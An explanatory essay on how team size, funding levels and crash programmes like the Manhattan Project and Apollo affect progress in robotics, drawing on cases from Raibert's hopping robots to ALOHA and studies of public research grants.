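Before Raibert, most walking machines kept enough feet on the ground that they could stop at any moment without falling. Raibert wanted machines that balanced by moving, as a running animal does, and his group at Carnegie Mellon built one with a single leg that had to keep hopping to stay up. *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion* (Raibert, Brown and colleagues, 1983), a report to DARPA, describes three ways to control balance. In one, the software chose where to put the foot while the machine was in the air and levelled the body while the foot was on the ground.

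Others had worked on the idea earlier. The report's bibliography listed about 350 works on legged movement, and a Japanese researcher, Matsuoka, had a one-legged hopping machine by 1980. Raibert's laboratory also grew. After it moved to MIT, a report by Raibert, Brown and colleagues, also called *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, had 12 authors. It described how the same balance methods worked for running between two surfaces in zero gravity. Raibert founded Boston Dynamics as a spin-off from MIT in 1992, and Google bought it in 2013, according to CBMM's *Marc Raibert*, a profile by an MIT research centre. The company put its four-legged robot Spot on general sale to businesses in 2020, for $74,500. Getting from a hopping leg to a product took nearly forty years, more DARPA money and a series of wealthy owners.

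*Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, a proposal by Brooks and Flynn, suggested sending many robots of one or two kilograms each, so that losing a few would not matter. At the time, NASA was paying for large prototypes such as Ambler, a six-legged walker from Carnegie Mellon that weighed about two and a half tonnes. In the year of the proposal, Brooks and Colin Angle, a new MIT graduate, helped start a small-rover project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, Brooks recalls that their company's tests of tiny rovers for a possible Moon mission forced NASA to add the Sojourner rover to its Pathfinder mission. Sojourner reached Mars in July 1997.

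That is Brooks's own account of his influence, and NASA's engineers would probably claim more of the credit. They designed Sojourner's suspension, for example. Brooks and Flynn had proposed a swarm of autonomous rovers, but NASA sent one rover of about 11 kg, and people on Earth chose its destinations. The small group helped NASA get a cheap first rover to Mars, but later rovers became much larger because scientists wanted them to carry more instruments. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, weighs about a tonne.

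Wang built his quadruped, XDog, at Shanghai University using inexpensive electric motors. The best-known four-legged robots of the time, from Boston Dynamics, used hydraulics, which are powerful but expensive and prone to leaks. An MIT group with DARPA money had already built a faster electric quadruped, so Wang's advance was mainly in cost. After a video of XDog attracted an investor, he left a job at the drone maker DJI and founded Unitree in 2016. In 2024 Unitree launched a small humanoid at 99,000 yuan, about $14,000, when many humanoids cost several times as much. A student could design a cheap leg, but making thousands required suppliers, test equipment and a factory.

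ALOHA addressed a different expense, that of recording examples for a robot to learn from. A person moves two small robot arms by hand, and two larger ones copy the motion while cameras record it. A neural network then learns to produce the motions from the images. It predicts a short run of movements at once, which gives small errors fewer chances to build up. Tony Zhao and three colleagues, mainly at Stanford and Berkeley, reported success rates of 80–90% on tasks such as putting a battery into a device, after about ten minutes of demonstrations per task.

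A 2024 paper with three authors described a wheeled version that cost about $32,000. The work's funders included the US Office of Naval Research and a robotics institute that Raibert runs, so money from one small-group success helped pay for another. Google DeepMind later collected more than 26,000 demonstrations on an improved ALOHA to teach it just five tasks. Two of the original authors helped found Physical Intelligence, and Zhao co-founded Sunday Robotics, which makes the table-clearing robot Memo. The $20,000 figure covers only the arms, cameras and computer. It leaves out salaries and the years of other people's research on motors and neural networks that made a cheap system possible.

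Who funds a group matters as much as its size. Raibert's team and the university teams in DARPA's later desert races were small, but they depended on a large public agency that was willing to support a risky idea.

### Breakthroughs that began in large groups

Honda's walking robots are the clearest counterexample. The company began work in secret in 1986 and showed P2, a humanoid about 1.8 metres tall, in 1996. P2 walked and climbed stairs with its computers and batteries on board, which no humanoid had done before. Honda built a long series of prototypes without needing to publish papers or win a new grant every few years, which would have been hard for a university laboratory.

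Large groups were also first with off-road robot vehicles, at Martin Marietta, and with public driverless taxis, at Waymo, which tested them for years with a fleet no small team could have afforded. Google's 2022 paper on RT-1, an early robot foundation model, had about 50 authors and used data from a fleet of robots.

These projects needed a lot of equipment or data before anyone could tell whether the idea worked. Raibert could test an idea about balance with a one-legged robot in one room, but a month of driving one car isn't enough to show whether a taxi is safe enough to run without a driver. In physics, the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, an article about the 2019 study, gives the Large Hadron Collider as an example of research that only a single huge collaboration can do.

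If so, the problem determines the size of the team. Developing a new kind of touch sensor for general-purpose robots looks like work for a small group, but measuring how often a robot breaks things in 10,000 homes does not.

### Why small groups might have an advantage

Wu suggests in *Small Teams Disrupt*, a web page about the 2019 study, that small groups have more to gain and less to lose from taking a risk. A large team has salaries to pay and needs a steady run of successes to keep its funding, a description that fits Martin Marietta well.

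Many small projects also give a sponsor many chances. If each has a probability *p* of success, and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of *N* projects succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose that $10 million will pay for one large project with a 30% chance of a breakthrough, or for 50 small ones with a 2% chance each. The small projects together have a 64% chance of producing at least one breakthrough. In the University of Chicago article, James Evans, a co-author of the 2019 study, similarly recommends that funders behave like venture capitalists, paying for many separate efforts and expecting most to fail.

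The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If each small project has only a 0.5% chance, the 50 together have a 22% chance, which is lower than the large project's. The calculation also holds only if the projects succeed or fail independently. Fifty laboratories that buy the same arm, train similar networks and lack a good robotic hand may all fail for the same reason. In that case, the fiftieth laboratory adds almost nothing to the chance of success, and it would be better to spend its money on developing a good hand.

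There is also some evidence that small teams do not keep whatever advantage they have when they are funded by ordinary grants. Wu and colleagues found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones in about 478,000 papers that acknowledged money from five large public funders, including the US National Science Foundation. Cautious reviewers may have rejected the stranger proposals, the teams may have felt bound to deliver what they had promised, or the small-team effect may never have been very strong. These correlations rely on the same disputed index, so they cannot show that a grant makes a team less original, but they are a reason for caution about simply dividing a large budget into small grants.

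### Why success stories cannot settle the question

The four robots above are famous because they succeeded. For every student whose quadruped led to a company, there may have been hundreds whose quadrupeds were abandoned, and nobody wrote histories of those projects.

Arguments in other fields also rely on chosen examples. *Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research* (2026) states that the small-team finding also applies to software engineering. Its example is REST, a widely used design for web services that Roy Fielding, a doctoral student, developed mostly with his adviser. REST shows that two people can produce something important, but one example can't show how often pairs or larger groups do so.

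Small groups could produce most of the breakthroughs even if each were much less likely to succeed than a large programme, because there are so many of them. If 1,000 small groups each had a 1% chance of a breakthrough and ten large programmes each had a 30% chance, the small groups would produce ten breakthroughs on average and the large programmes three. A historian who looked only at those 13 successes would find that 77% came from small groups, though each large programme was 30 times as likely to succeed. To know which was the better investment, the historian would also need to know the cost of all 1,010 attempts, including the 997 that failed.

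The answer also depends on where the story begins. Someone who starts the history of Spot with the hopping leg will credit half a dozen people in a laboratory, while someone who starts with its sale to customers will credit a company with hundreds of employees. Starting with the 350 works in Raibert's bibliography makes it hard to credit any single group.

A fairer test would start with a complete list, such as every robotics project that DARPA funded in 1981, including those now forgotten. Researchers would record each project's size and cost, then find out what became of it.

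## How much faster does research go when funding grows?

Doubling research funding usually shortens the time to a result by much less than half, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps take the same time however many researchers there are. Several careful studies have found that public funding leads to more inventions, but they measured patents, company growth and productivity rather than years saved, and the most detailed ones cover medicine and energy. Estimating the effect on robots therefore requires a simple model and some judgement about which findings apply.

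### A model of extra effort

Economists often assume that the pace of research is proportional to

*S*^λ

where *S* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces results twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the gain is smaller, perhaps because two laboratories spend a year on the same idea without knowing it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, call this problem "stepping on toes".

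Multiplying effort by *m* cuts a task of *T* years to *T*/*m*^λ years. If *s* of those years consist of steps that have to happen one after another, only the rest can shrink, and the task takes

*s* + (*T* − *s*)/*m*^λ years.

Suppose a good robot hand will take ten years to develop at today's level of effort, and λ is 0.5. Doubling the effort divides the time by √2, so the hand takes about 7.1 years. Now suppose four of the ten years cannot run in parallel, because engineers have to wear out one prototype before they know how to design the next. The other six years shrink to about 4.2, so the hand takes about 8.2 years.

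| Research effort | Years if λ = 1 | Years if λ = 0.5 | Years if λ = 0.5 and four years cannot shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 times | 5 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 10 times | 1 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 100 times | 0.1 | 1 | 4.6 |

Doubling the budget can also raise the total cost. If λ is 1, the sponsor pays double for five years instead of the old budget for ten, and spends the same amount overall. In the last column, the sponsor pays double for 8.2 years, equal to 16.5 years of the old budget, and gets the hand less than two years sooner.

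Economists disagree on the value of λ. Bloom and colleagues mostly use 1 and check their results with 3/4. A value of 3/4 would cut the ten years to 5.9 if every step could run in parallel. They also expect λ to be lower when effort doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. One economist they cite has considered values above 1, since researchers can learn from one another. The 0.5 in the example is an illustration, and it is fairly pessimistic for a slow expansion.

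### What public money has bought

The best studies use funding that arrived partly by luck. Sponsors prefer fields that already look promising, so simply comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones would be misleading.

Medical research in the United States is a good example. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), each institute covers a disease or part of the body and has its own budget. Panels of scientists score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. An application just above the cutoff is hardly better than one just below it. Some areas, such as cell signalling in cancer, happen to have more of their borderline applications above the cutoff than expected, and so receive a windfall.

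*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used these windfalls to estimate how NIH money affected patents by drug and biotechnology companies between 1980 and 2012. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This figure is net of any cuts companies made to their own research in response to the public money. Half of the patents were for a different disease from the one the grant targeted.

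The figure of 2.7 is weak evidence about robotics, because drug companies depend on patents to earn back their research costs, whereas ALVINN and the A* route-finding method spread through robotics mainly as published ideas. Robotics probably does resemble medicine in that research finds unexpected uses, since today's robots rely on chips and neural networks that people developed largely for other purposes. If so, a sponsor who counts only the robots that come out of a robot programme will miss much of the benefit.

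Sabrina Howell studied companies that look more like robot start-ups. The US Department of Energy gives small firms a first grant of up to $150,000 to test an idea, and winners can apply for a second of up to $1 million. Officials rank the applicants, about 11 in each competition, without knowing how many will win. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), she compared firms that ranked just above and just below the winning cutoff between 1995 and 2013.

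The first grant raised a firm's patents by about 250%, from an average of 12, on a measure that gives more weight to patents cited by later ones. It also increased staff by about 19% and revenue by 15%. In an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) found that a grant raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

The second grant did much less. It doubled weighted patents from an average of 20 and had no detectable effect on staff or revenue. By these figures, the first grant produced about ten times as many weighted patents per dollar, but this overstates how quickly returns fall. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER overview of this research, that almost 40% of the first-round winners never applied for the second grant, and that these were disproportionately firms that had found venture capital.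 The larger grants may therefore have gone to weaker firms.

These results apply best to robot companies that are short of money. Energy start-ups have long development times, considerable technical uncertainty and trouble finding private finance, according to a review of the grants by Issues in Science and Technology (2026). A small firm developing touch sensors for robot hands might well face the same problems. But Howell found no measurable effect for coal and natural gas technologies. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* attributes this to those firms being less short of finance. A humanoid maker with wealthy investors is probably more like those firms, so a small grant would hardly change its plans.

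How a sponsor asks for ideas also matters. The US Air Force used to invite small firms to solve narrowly defined problems, such as replacing the silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also let them propose anything they thought it might need. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital and to have the military adopt its technology, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect. Part of the difference arose because the open competitions attracted newer firms, but firms that entered both kinds showed it too. This fits the history of the Autonomous Land Vehicle, where DARPA's yearly targets did less for robotics than the freedom it gave Carnegie Mellon.

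### Benefits that reach other people

A firm's own patents are only part of the benefit of a grant. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied the same kind of energy grants, using the extra money that some American states add when a local firm wins. The extra money depends on where the firm is, not on how promising its technology looks. According to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, Myers and Lanahan matched the wording of the government's calls for proposals to types of patent so they could look for effects on firms that had received nothing.

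For every patent by a firm with a grant, other inventors produced three more. About 60% of this wider benefit stayed in the United States, and much of it was in technologies quite different from those the grants funded. There are similar examples in robotics. An entrant in DARPA's desert races, for instance, went on to sell a laser scanner to the self-driving industry. But the ratio may be different in robotics, and a patent may not bring a useful robot any closer.

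Looking only at patents can make a funding cut seem helpful. Howell and four colleagues found that when federal money for university research fell, researchers' chance of founding a high-technology company nearly halved, but their chance of being named as inventors on a patent doubled, probably because companies replaced some of the lost money and claimed rights to the results.

Measuring national productivity avoids this problem but reveals less about any particular technology. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens examined every major change in five US agencies' research budgets since the Second World War, and isolated those that were largely unexpected and that other causes of growth did not seem to explain. More money for civilian research eventually raised business productivity, with the clearest gains 8 to 15 years later. They estimate a return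 of 140% to 210%, so an extra dollar in the country's stock of civilian public research adds roughly $1.40 to $2.10 to output each year.

Some of the benefit also goes abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* that US public research raised productivity in 69 other countries, with the largest effect after about 12 years. They calculate that the worldwide return on civilian research is about twice the return to the United States alone. A country that pays for robot research should therefore expect foreign manufacturers to use some of it.

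Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that military research funding produces a lasting gain in productivity within 15 years, which matters for robotics because DARPA has paid for so much of it. The finding does not show that DARPA wasted its money on robots, because a 15-year window opening in 1984, when work on the Autonomous Land Vehicle began, would have closed in 1999, before the desert races and driverless taxis. They also point out that extra military money goes mostly to development and product improvement, while extra civilian money does more for basic research and universities. By that measure, DARPA's money for Navlab looks more like civilian research funding than its contract with Martin Marietta does.

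None of these studies provides a value for λ that is usable in the model. But they do suggest that starting to fund basic robot research in 2027 would have little effect on the economy before 2035.

### Why extra money buys less

One reason is that the easier ideas tend to come first. The best-known data is on computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. They measured effort as companies' research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity, the rate of improvement per unit of effort, halved about every ten years. With narrower or broader counts of the industry's spending, productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and 26.

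Ideas becoming harder to find is a different problem from duplicated work, but the two are hard to separate in the data. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5, an 18-fold rise in effort should raise the pace only about fourfold. Since the pace did not rise at all, ideas would have become about four times harder to find, not 18 times. In either case, the industry had to keep increasing its effort to maintain the same pace.

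Bloom and colleagues also found research productivity falling outside the chip industry. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and it fell in more than 85% of the companies they examined. For the American economy as a whole, it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

They did not study robots, and robotics might differ. They measured steady percentage growth without end, whereas a household robot only has to become good enough. The final improvements needed to get there could still follow the same pattern. Cutting breakages from one in ten plates to one in a hundred is the same percentage reduction as cutting them from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, but the second cut may take more research because the common causes of failure are already gone.

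Diminishing returns also appear in the size of individual grants. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, examined 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. They fitted the equation

*I* = *aF*^*b*

where *F* is a researcher's funding, *I* is a measure of impact and *a* is a constant. If *b* is below 1, doubling a grant less than doubles its impact. For the number of papers, *b* was between 0.39 and 0.84. For highly cited papers it was between 0.22 and 0.43. The results for total citations were less clear, because none of those slopes differed reliably from 1.

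Fortin and Currie estimated that two small grants produced 20% more highly cited papers than one grant twice the size. Funding explained no more than 28% of the differences between researchers, and those whose grants grew did not later publish more on average. This evidence is weaker than Azoulay's or Howell's because Fortin and Currie had no funding cutoff that separated similar researchers by chance.

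*b* and λ measure different things, so *b* is the wrong value to use for λ. A low *b* means that one person with twice the money does less than twice as much. A sponsor could avoid that limit by paying twice as many people, and λ describes what happens then. Equipment also matters more in robotics than it usually does in ecology, because a laboratory that can't afford a robot can't test much, though cheap systems such as ALOHA have made this less of a problem.

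Funding can double the number of researchers only if there are enough people to hire. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most research spending goes to salaries and that the supply of scientists and engineers grows slowly. When the US government spent more on research, a good part of the increase went into higher pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, which would make the true effect about two-thirds to three-quarters of the estimate.

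Suppose a government doubles its budget for robot hands, all of it goes on salaries, and competition for experienced engineers pushes their pay up by 25%. The doubled budget then buys only 1.6 times the effort, and the hand in the earlier example takes 8.7 years instead of 8.2. Other employers have to match the higher salaries too, so some private projects may shrink. The effect should fade over the years it takes universities to train more engineers.

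### Steady money or a surge?

From 1998 to 2003, Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then almost froze it. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008), by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, puts the increase at 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of research. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising, but not much faster than before.

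The worst problems came after the growth stopped. Between 2003 and 2006 the NIH cut new awards by 20%, just as researchers who had trained during the boom were applying for their own grants. Scientists submitted more applications to improve their chances, and by 2007 successful applicants were writing about two proposals for each award. Freeman and Van Reenen suspect that this pushed people towards safe topics, although the programme was meant to produce breakthroughs. They admit that nobody can be sure a slower increase would have produced more science.

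The argument for gradual growth rests on the cost of expanding quickly. Many economic models assume that this cost rises with the square of the increase, so hiring 100 researchers in one year costs 100² = 10,000 units, while hiring 20 a year for five years costs 5 × 20² = 2,000. The slower expansion costs a fifth as much, but it provides only 300 researcher-years of work in the first five years, compared with 500. A sponsor in a hurry might reasonably pay the difference, though this would make less sense if the sponsor then cut the budget in year six.

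Brooks argues for patience with an example from robotics. A robot moving through an unknown building has to map the building and work out its own position at the same time. Small errors build up, so it gradually loses track of where it is. In March 1985, at a conference in St Louis, Brooks and two researchers from Toulouse independently presented the same solution. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before, it can correct its estimates of its position there and at all the points it passed between the two visits.

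Brooks's *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes how slowly the method developed from there. Two other researchers improved the mathematics in 1986, and hundreds of people then worked on the method for 20 years. Early this century it worked passably with laser scanners but still not with cameras. It became practical about thirty years after the conference, and drones and farm robots now depend on it. Brooks concludes that research needs "sustained steady funding".

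The example is better evidence against a short surge than for steady funding. Cameras finally became practical because of cheap graphics processors, which chip makers produced in large numbers to meet demand for neural networks. More map-making researchers in 1986 could not have made those chips arrive much sooner. If 20 of the 30 years were spent waiting for computers, doubling the research effort with λ at 0.5 would have saved only about three years. A sponsor could in principle have saved money by stopping in 1990 and starting again when the chips were ready, but nobody knew when that would be, and the people who understood the problem would have found other jobs.

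### AI agents as research staff

Much of the evidence above comes from a time when more research meant hiring more people. AI agents can write software, run experiments on computers and analyse the results, so research may now be able to grow without as much hiring. A laboratory can start a hundred agents in an afternoon and stop them when funding ends. This removes most of the delay that Goolsbee described and much of the cost of a surge, because agents don't need six years of training or new jobs afterwards.

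OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how AI is driving research inside the company, which aims to build an automated AI researcher. The report is only a partial guide to robotics, because most research on AI models happens on computers.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much software agents might help a robotics laboratory. If agents did half of each researcher's work and checking their results took no time, the researchers could get twice as much done. For the robot hand, that would be like doubling the staff and would cut ten years to 8.2. If checking took up a fifth of the time saved, the researchers would get only about 1.7 times as much done. The true gain in robotics is probably smaller still, because robots also need mechanical work that software agents can't do.

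Agents also cost money. If one researcher's agents cost $1,000 a day, for example, they would cost $250,000 over 250 working days. Twenty days of that spending would cover the $20,000 of hardware in the original ALOHA. At that price, a university robotics group would need a much larger grant to give agents to everyone.

Agents could also lower λ, because a hundred copies of one model may all choose the same promising idea, unlike a hundred engineers from different laboratories, who disagree about what to try. Politics also limits the pace of research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist responded to the acceleration by urging companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules.

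Even with very capable agents, physical work would limit how fast research goes. In the example, a hundred times the research effort cuts the hand's development time to 4.6 years, and any further increase could save at most another 0.6 years. Shortening the physical steps from four years to three would save a full year. So as research labour gets cheaper, it makes sense to spend a larger share of a robotics budget on workshops, prototypes and places to test them.

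Money can speed up some physical tests by buying more robots. To be 95% confident that a robot breaks something less than once in 1,000 hours, a team needs about 3,000 hours of operation without a breakage, if breakages happen at random. One robot running day and night would take 125 days, but a hundred robots could do it in 30 hours. Tests of wear are harder to speed up. If a gearbox fails after 5,000 hours of use, engineers have to run it for about seven months to find out, unless they can devise a harsher test that wears it out in the same way. They then have to build a better gearbox and test that too.

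## Would a Manhattan Project or Apollo programme for robots work?

The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years, and Apollo landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy asked for it. A similar effort could plausibly shorten the wait for a robot with a precise specification, such as one that cleans any home without help, though nobody knows by how much. Such an effort would be a poor way to pursue a machine with a mind, because the engineers would not know what to build or how to recognise success.

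### The Atom Project

Mitsuo Kawato, who ran a brain-research laboratory at the Japanese institute ATR, made the most serious proposal of this kind for robots. Around 2003 he called for a national project to build an independent humanoid with the intelligence, senses and movement of a five-year-old child. He named the project after Atom, the robot boy known in English as Astro Boy.

Kawato observed that robots were worse than a child of two or three at following a conversation, making sense of a scene and moving smoothly. He concluded that robotics was stuck and that scientists did not understand the brain, and he thought that work on each problem would help with the other. A program that makes a robot arm reach for a cup is also a hypothesis about how the brain controls an arm. MIT Technology Review's *What We Can Learn from Robots* describes how his group tested such ideas by scanning people's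 brains while they learned to use an altered computer mouse.

The laboratory already had a humanoid called DB with 24 skills, including juggling, air hockey and an Okinawan folk dance. It had learned many of them by watching people. But DB was a long way from a general-purpose robot. It could not walk, its computers filled several racks, and a different scientist had to start each behaviour.

Kawato also made a political argument for the Atom Project. He thought Japan was wasting huge sums on quick fixes for its economy. Apollo had given Americans a goal that anyone could understand after the shock of Sputnik, and he believed it left behind useful technology, from Teflon pans to computer science (though Teflon was discovered in 1938, long before Apollo). He expected the Atom Project to improve phones, care robots or rehabilitation, but could not say which.

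Accounts of the schedule differ. Kawato himself wrote of building the robot "within the next ten years", or by about 2013. *Multi-Billion Dollar A.I. project pays Tribute to Tezuka*, by Christopher Macdonald, summarised a Japan Times report from August 2003 that gave 30 years and 50 billion yen a year, then about $425 million. Time's *Mitsuo Kawato* also gives 30 years. About two years after the Japan Times report, when Kawato was lobbying the government with Sony and Honda, Technology Review reported an estimate of at least $500 million a year for 30 years. Perhaps the ten years referred to a first version. If not, the forecast either failed in 2013 or remains open until 2033, depending on which schedule is correct.

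The total would have been 1.5 trillion yen, a much smaller commitment relative to Japan's economy than Apollo was to America's. Spending 50 billion yen a year would have taken about 0.01% of Japan's annual output, while Apollo took 0.4% of America's at its peak.

Japan never funded the project on that scale. According to Technology Review, Kawato's laboratory did get $8 million for a five-year project to rebuild DB. This appears to be the project that ATR's timeline lists as running from 2004 to 2008 and completing a humanoid called CB-i. Its researchers worked on walking, stepping to recover balance and hitting a ball with a bat. They had less than 0.4% of the yearly budget that Kawato wanted, so the absence of a robot five-year-old in 2013 is weak evidence about whether the full project would have worked.

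### What the originals cost

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were much larger. Stine's report for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), compares their budgets. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) gives the Manhattan Project's peak staff, and Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* gives the number of people who worked on Apollo.

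| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Goal reached | First test in July 1945 | First landing in July 1969 |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of US output in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| People | About 125,000 at the peak | About 400,000 in all |

The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives a higher figure for Apollo, $309 billion in 2025 dollars. This estimate includes ground facilities, salaries and overheads, and is adjusted for inflation with an index of aerospace prices. Today, 0.4% of US output would be more than $120 billion a year.

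Money alone does not explain the results. The American government spent $118 billion (also in 2008 dollars) on energy technology between 1974 and 2008, and Stine notes that people generally consider that effort less successful. The bomb and the Moon landing had several other advantages, some of which robotics shares.

### How robotics compares

Both programmes had an agreed end point. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, the scholars of science Martin and Halina point out that after the first test explosion everyone on the project knew they had succeeded. A sponsor could write a similar test for a cleaning robot, such as cleaning the kitchen, bathroom and floors of 1,000 randomly chosen homes with no remote operator and breaking something in fewer than ten of them. Kawato's goal of a robot with the abilities of a five-year-old is harder to test, because people would disagree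 about which abilities count. There is no accepted test for whether a machine has a mind.

Public programmes don't always choose the clearer kind of goal. Besides its aim for 2050, Japan's Moonshot programme aims for more than 90% of people to feel comfortable with its robots "under certain conditions" by 2030, according to the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3*. The programme could meet the 2030 target by choosing easy conditions.

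Scientists had also answered the main scientific questions beforehand. They discovered the neutron in 1932 and nuclear fission in 1938. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argues in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* that they had worked out the essentials of a bomb by the summer of 1942. For Apollo, engineers could calculate much of what they needed from an equation published in 1903:

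Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the speed a rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its masses before and after it burns its fuel. Leaving Earth orbit for the Moon takes about 3.1 km/s of added speed, and the exhaust of Apollo's upper stage left at about 4.1 km/s. Before building the rocket, engineers could therefore calculate that it had to weigh about 2.1 times as much before the burn as after it (*e*^(3.1/4.1)).

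Engineers understand the mechanics of arms and motors well, but they have not yet worked out how to build good hands or make robots work reliably in unfamiliar kitchens. They also have no equation for predicting how much practice a robot needs before it stops breaking plates. A cleaning robot therefore only partly meets the condition that the underlying science be understood. A conscious machine does not meet it, since scientists do not agree on what produces consciousness in people.

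Hiroaki Kitano makes a similar distinction in *Essence of Moonshot Project*, a set of slides for the Japanese government. Reaching the Moon is a moonshot, but "understanding all about the Moon" is a different kind of research that needs a different organisation. Kitano's example of a robot moonshot is RoboCup, which aims for a team of autonomous humanoids to beat the human football world champions by 2050. RoboCup's goal is as clear as Apollo's, but it relies on competitions among many groups instead of one central agency. Kitano also credits RoboCup with producing technology that the warehouse-robot company Kiva used before Amazon bought the company for $775 million.

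The Manhattan Project tried three ways of enriching uranium, two ways of making plutonium and four bomb designs at once, according to Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management*, which draws on a paper by Lenfle and Loch. In spring 1944 the engineers found that a gun-like design would not work with plutonium. They could switch quickly to implosion, which squeezes the metal from all sides, because another group had been developing it as a backup. The uranium methods also turned out to work best in combination, with one process feeding slightly enriched material to the others. For Apollo, by contrast, NASA compared several routes to the Moon on paper and chose one in 1962.

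Robotics could meet this condition fairly easily. A public programme could fund very different designs for robot hands, including some that investors consider unpromising, so that they would not all fail for the same reason. It could also keep funding the backups after a favourite emerged.

Household robots differ most from the bomb and the Moon rocket in who would buy them. The American government was the only customer for both projects, and it did not need either to be cheap. Each of Apollo's six landings cost about $50 billion, by the Planetary Society's figure. Families would care about the price. A $20,000 robot that lasts five years costs $4,000 a year before repairs, while a cleaner who charges $50 a week costs $2,600, so the robot would have to do more than replace the cleaner. Moravec's Apollo-scale thinking machine would also have been too expensive for families.

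Stine's energy case shows what can happen when a programme's success depends on private buyers. The government wanted energy technology that was varied, clean and commercially viable, and these goals sometimes conflicted. In 1980 it set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large fuel projects that industry considered too risky. The corporation closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheaper.

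A last advantage was that most of the bomb project was engineering and production. The factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, took about 80% of the money, while the Los Alamos laboratory took 4%, according to Wellerstein. Robot makers could use factories on that scale too, but only once they had a design worth copying. A sponsor who ordered ten million of today's robot hands might find them inadequate. The bomb's managers took a similar gamble when they began building a huge uranium plant before anyone had a satisfactory filter for it, but they could measure what the filter had to do and had other methods if it failed.

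### The historians' objections

Wellerstein's main objection is that people who call for a new Manhattan Project forget how it was run. Secrecy affected every part of it, including the budget. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be ruinous. In December 1942 Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. The project's aim also changed. Scientists began the work to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb, but by the end most officials assumed that the United States would use its own.

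A robot programme would have to be public, so it would probably not survive a fivefold overrun. Martin and Halina give the example of the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 after its estimated cost rose to $12 billion. The Manhattan Project and Apollo could keep spending when their problems proved harder than expected, so copying their schedules is misleading without also assuming that kind of funding.

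Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 about general AI, not robots, and some of their arguments have held up better than others. They argued that a crash programme is a risky investment when nobody understands the principles of intelligence. AI has since become very capable without that understanding. Companies found that training larger networks on more data kept improving them, and a dependable trend like this can partly substitute for a theory. Martin and Halina also thought that nobody would raise money on the scale of the Manhattan Project outside a war, but technology companies now spend more than that on AI data centres every year.

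They also pointed out that refugees from Europe had brought an extraordinary number of physicists to the United States in the 1930s, and that the war let the government put them to work on a single goal. A modern government cannot order roboticists to leave rival companies, but this seems less important for robots, since competing teams made rapid progress in DARPA's desert races. The fear of a Nazi bomb is harder to replace as a motive. Governments worry about labour shortages and China, but neither concern is likely to make them accept any cost for a robot that cleans homes.

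Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison for AI. Private companies built it piece by piece, people argued about who should control it, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. Household robots seem much more like the grid than like the bomb. The grid comparison also covers what happens after the first success. A programme that produced only six superb cleaning robots would have failed, whereas Apollo met its goal even though the money then stopped and nobody walked on the Moon again for at least fifty years after 1972.

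### The programmes that people leave out

People who call for a "Manhattan Project" are choosing a successful project as their comparison. Wellerstein asks why they so rarely invoke the War on Cancer. He suspects that the programme looks like a failure because cancer still kills so many people, although doctors can now treat more kinds of it.

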